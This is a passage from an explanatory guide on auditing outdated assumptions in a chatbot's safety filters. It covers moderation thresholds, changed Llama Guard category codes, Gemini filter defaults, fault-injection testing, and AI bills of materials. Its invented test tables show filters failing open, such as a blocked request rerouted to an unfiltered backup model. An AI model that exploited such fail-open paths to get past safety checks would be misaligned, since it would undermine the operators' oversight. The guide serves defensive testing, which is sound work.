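Ordinary software provides good evidence for this approach. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that had to work after updates to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Some updates raised no error. For example, one made Python's `sum()` slightly more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals stored in a ledger. The researchers listed the possible repairs for each program and measured how many of the wrong ones would pass a check before release.

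With typical inputs only, the check let through 41% of wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note cut this to 6.5%, while the check rejected only about 1% of correct repairs. Writing these inputs doesn't require an expert. When a cheap AI model wrote up to three per task from the release note and the visible requirements, 7% of wrong repairs got through.

The method is weaker against wrong programs that match the old output on typical inputs. When the researchers added such programs, 17% still passed the check with the extra input. In a separate experiment where models wrote whole programs, the extra input reduced the share of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs that passed from 71% to only 48%, though the model wrote few wrong programs.

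A safety classifier is also less predictable than `sum()`, so testing one input per change is not enough. The sample sizes for canary sets apply here too. An integrator with time for only a few tests should still base them on the provider's change notice.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Suppose the filter package contains a rule that withholds any answer labelled S6. A reviewer can see that the rule does what its author intended, but whether it protects privacy depends on which version of Llama Guard is running on another team's server. Error handling is even harder to review, because a failed request may pass through retries and default values in several libraries before it reaches the company's code.

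*Fault injection* tests this part directly. The auditor replaces a tool's reply with a faulty or unexpected one and watches what the application does:

1. Put a small program between the chatbot and the tool that forwards requests and can replace replies. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing AI agents, works this way.
2. From a test account, send a harmless message such as "How do I restart my router?"
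3. Replace the tool's reply with a zero, an unknown label or an error.
4. Record what the customer sees, what the chatbot logs and whether anybody gets an alert.
5. Check that the replacement actually happened, then repeat the message without it.

The broadband company might get these (invented) results:

| Injected reply | What should happen | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI returns 0 for harassment, with no input type listed as checked | Treat the message as unchecked | Logged it as clean |
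| OpenAI times out | Retry, then pass the chat to a person | Retried three times, then let the message through |
| Llama Guard returns "unsafe" and S15 | Withhold the answer and alert the team | Showed the answer, because no rule mentions S15 |
| Gemini returns HTTP 400 with the code `safety` | Apologise and log a block | Sent the message to a backup model with no filter |

None of these tests required harmful content, so they are easy to run often. But they test only what the chatbot does with the tool's reply. Checking the reply itself still requires real inputs, because an injected S6 would show that the rule works but not that Llama Guard no longer returns S6 for privacy.

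The harmless message also prevents a false pass, because Gemini might refuse a real threat even if the moderation check had failed open. *SSCBench* (2026) similarly points out that two runs of a tool-using agent can have the same fault and the same outcome, even though a later tool call revealed the correct information in only one of them. The test log should therefore record whether a message was stopped and which component stopped it.

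One injection per fault is often enough for ordinary code, which usually does the same thing every time it gets the same reply, but a model that reads tool results is less consistent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and injected four kinds of fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a plausible but wrong value. The models treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error but only 59% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials with no injected fault, so the 59% figure overstates their ability to notice wrong values.

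*AgentCheck* found a similar gap. Its five agent configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 trials when the fault affected a tool's execution and 4.8 when it affected data quality.

For the chatbot, the auditor should therefore spend more time on believable wrong replies, such as another customer's account balance, than on timeouts. The repair should also be in code, such as a check that the account number in the reply matches the one in the request. Kraishan found that adding an instruction to check each tool result did not improve detection.

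The last step in the procedure, checking that the fault took effect, is easy to skip. In Kraishan's experiment, the missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of trials and the renamed-parameter fault in only 74%, because the agent sometimes never called the affected tool. An auditor who didn't check would have counted the other trials as successes.

### The chatbot's results

The company then tests the four assumptions in its register. To test the label, it replaces Gemini's answer with prepared text, so that Llama Guard checks the same words each time. All the test results below are invented:

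| Assumption | Evidence that it may be stale | Test | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: S6 means privacy | Meta moved privacy to S7 in Llama Guard 3, and the filter team upgraded in March 2026 | Ten answers containing an invented customer's address and card number | Llama Guard returns S7 for eight and "safe" for two; the chatbot shows all ten | Convert codes to names with a separate table for each version, and add a pattern check for card numbers |
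| Threshold: 0.8 separates abuse from complaints | OpenAI has shut down the model that the company tested in 2024 | Rescore the same 300 messages | Stops 27 of 30 abusive messages and 19 of 270 complaints; in 2024 it stopped 24 and 2 | Raise the threshold to 0.92, which stops 25 and 3, and request the dated snapshot |
| Default: Gemini's filters are on | Google's current page gives "Off" for this model | One abusive prompt, sent ten times | No request fails with the code `safety` | Set a threshold for every category and handle the `safety` error |
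| Refusal count: the model wrote every apology | LangChain's default block message starts with the same words | Sort 200 counted answers by the component that wrote them | 130 from LangChain, 50 refusals by Gemini and 20 partial answers | Log blocks separately, change LangChain's message, and judge a random sample of all answers |

The last row shows how a wrapper can distort a statistic. When LangChain's component blocks something, it returns by default the message "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that request", along with the flagged categories. The company's dashboard counted these messages as refusals by Gemini. If OpenAI's classifier had become stricter, Gemini would have appeared more cautious on the dashboard.

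The company can't rerun the 2024 model, so it has to trust its old notes. The rise from 2 to 19 wrongly stopped complaints is large enough to act on, but 30 abusive messages are too few to choose between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.92, so the new threshold should be provisional until people have labelled more messages.

### Ranking, owners and review dates

An auditor can rank the failures simply by multiplying the number of cases each week by the harm of each case. The company handles about 5,000 customer messages a week, about 1% of them abusive. If the complaints in its test resemble the other 4,950 messages, the threshold now wrongly ends about 348 chats a week, up from 37 in 2024. The filter's logs contain three answers a week labelled S7. When the company replays a week of messages with Gemini's filters on, the filters block four.

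The company decides that a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a wrongly ended chat, and a leak of personal data 200 times as bad.

| Failure | Extra cases per week | Harm per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Threshold | 311 | 1 | 311 |
| Default | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Refusal count | None directly | | |

The order depends on the weights. If a leak were only 100 times as bad as a wrongly ended chat, the label and the threshold would be almost equal in priority. The effort each repair takes also matters. Setting Gemini's thresholds takes a few lines of code, so the company should do it the same day, even though it ranks third. The refusal count harms nobody directly, but managers may use it to choose the next model.

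Each entry then needs a named person as its owner, because if a whole team owns it, everybody can assume that somebody else is watching. The owner of the label's entry should be on the filter team, which decides when to upgrade Llama Guard. The chatbot's developers should get a copy of every change to that entry.

A review date limits how long an unnoticed change can last. The company might review the label and threshold every three months and the others every six. It should review them sooner after a new model name, an updated client library, a change notice or an unexplained jump in blocks. The automated tests can also raise a warning when an entry passes its review date, so that the register doesn't go out of date too.

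### How much an audit misses

The studies by Chen, Zhu and colleagues and by Kraishan support particular steps of this procedure. Neither compared companies that audited their safety tools with companies that didn't, so they can't show how many stale assumptions a full audit would find, how much harm it would prevent, or whether it would be worth the staff time. The order of the steps and the three-month interval are based on judgement.

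A company can collect some evidence of its own. One method is to plant ten known errors in a copy of the system and see how many the auditor finds. Another is to have two people audit the same system separately. If one finds *a* stale assumptions, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*.

If two people find 12 and 10 assumptions, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The formula assumes that they work independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. But both will probably miss the assumptions hidden deepest inside wrappers, so the true total is likely higher.

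### What a provider can do from outside

A provider can see how its customers use the service, even though it can't read their code. Suppose the provider that retrained its `harassment` classifier wants to know which customers are at risk before it switches off version 4.

Usage logs let the provider count requests by customer, model version and settings. These counts show who still uses version 4 and who omits a setting, but not which threshold a customer applies or what happens when a score exceeds it. The provider should contact small customers as well as large ones, since a small helpline may have more at stake than a busy games forum.

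**Questionnaires.** A few concrete questions can fill the gap, such as what the customer's product does when the score reaches its threshold, and what it does if the provider's service doesn't respond. Customers may answer from memory, so their answers can contain the same stale assumptions as their code. Comparing the answers with the logs can expose some of these assumptions. If a customer writes that it sets every threshold explicitly, but its requests contain none, the provider has found a problem the customer doesn't know about.

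**Shared test cases.** Customers can send the provider a few inputs with the decisions they expect, and the provider can run these on each new version before release. Chen, Zhu and colleagues list this approach, *consumer-driven contract testing*, among the established ways to specify behaviour. For the broadband company, one case might be an angry complaint about a bill, which must score below the company's threshold. As with canaries, the provider should keep these cases out of its training data.

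Before cut-over, it is better to ask a customer to run the notice's test comments through its own product and return the decisions than to have it click "I have read the notice", which confirms very little. If the customer still blocks "The minister is a lying coward" under version 5, it either has another rule for such comments or is still using version 4 somewhere, and the provider can ask which.

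Privacy limits what the provider can inspect. The provider can usually decide whom to contact by counting versions and settings, which doesn't require reading anyone's messages. Guessing a customer's threshold from message text would be far more intrusive, and the provider may have promised not to store that text. Even usage counts can reveal details of a customer's business, such as a sudden rise in self-harm flags at a small clinic. The provider should restrict who can see such data and delete it after the migration. Shared test cases should use invented messages, since real ones may identify the people who wrote them.

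Some integrators will never answer. Their contact address may belong to someone who has left, or they may use the tool through a reseller that doesn't share its customers' names. People who download an open-weight guard model such as Llama Guard and run it themselves leave no usage logs with Meta. For these integrators, the provider has to put the warning where their software or developers will encounter it, such as in the response, the client library or the model's files. It can also contact the maintainers of popular wrappers. If LangChain changed its default from an alias to a snapshot, every developer who hadn't specified a model would get the change when they updated the package.

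If a customer has not replied by the final day, returning an error is still usually safer than redirecting its requests, though outreach cannot rule out that an application fails open.

### AI bills of materials and NIST guidance

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of a product's components, which helps a company quickly check whether it uses a package with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and related information. Voluntary guidelines from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), dated May 2026, set out seven groups of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. These include each model's name, version and known limitations, the external services the system calls, and security controls such as input and output filters.

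For the broadband company, a bill with only these elements would help with some of the audit and not the rest:

| Assumption | What the bill would record | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Llama Guard 3 is a component | The chatbot's rule still looks for S6 |
| Threshold | The chatbot calls OpenAI's moderation service | The chatbot acts at 0.8 |
| Default | The system has input and output filters | Gemini's adjustable filters are off |
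| Refusal count | Nothing specific | The dashboard counts LangChain's messages |

The bill is most useful for the first step of the audit. If Meta renumbered its categories again, an integrator could search its bills for every product that contains Llama Guard, including those that use it through the filter package. The bill is less useful for hosted models. The guidelines call for a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each model's files, but authors without access to the files are supposed to write "unknown". The bill for a hosted classifier could therefore be identical before and after a silent change.

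The working group warns that a bill of materials is not sufficient and needs to be connected to other security tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in guidance on bills of materials for all software, notes that AI systems and cloud services may need additional elements. The broadband company could add a link to its assumption register in the G7 entry on the system's inputs and outputs, since that entry can already link to documentation about how those inputs and outputs affect the system's decisions.

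Bills that software generates automatically are unlikely to contain much about meaning. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100:

| Type of information | Average completeness |
|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the format version and serial number | 100% |
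| Basic facts about the model, such as its name and licence | 82% |
| Links to outside sources | 68% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 40% |
| Model card, including limitations and safety risks | 20% |

The part that an auditor of safety assumptions needs most is the weakest. The score also measures only whether a field is present, so a bill that described S6 as privacy would get the same score after Meta moved privacy to S7.

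The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more general guide, the AI Risk Management Framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the framework stresses traceability and the documentation of data, system inputs, design, model development and system outputs. An assumption register serves that aim well by documenting what the company believes an output means and where the belief came from. But the framework's advice is broad and leaves the level of detail to the company. An auditor can test an entry like "a harassment score of 0.8 ends the chat, last tested in December 2026" but not one like "The chatbot uses a moderation score", although both document an output.
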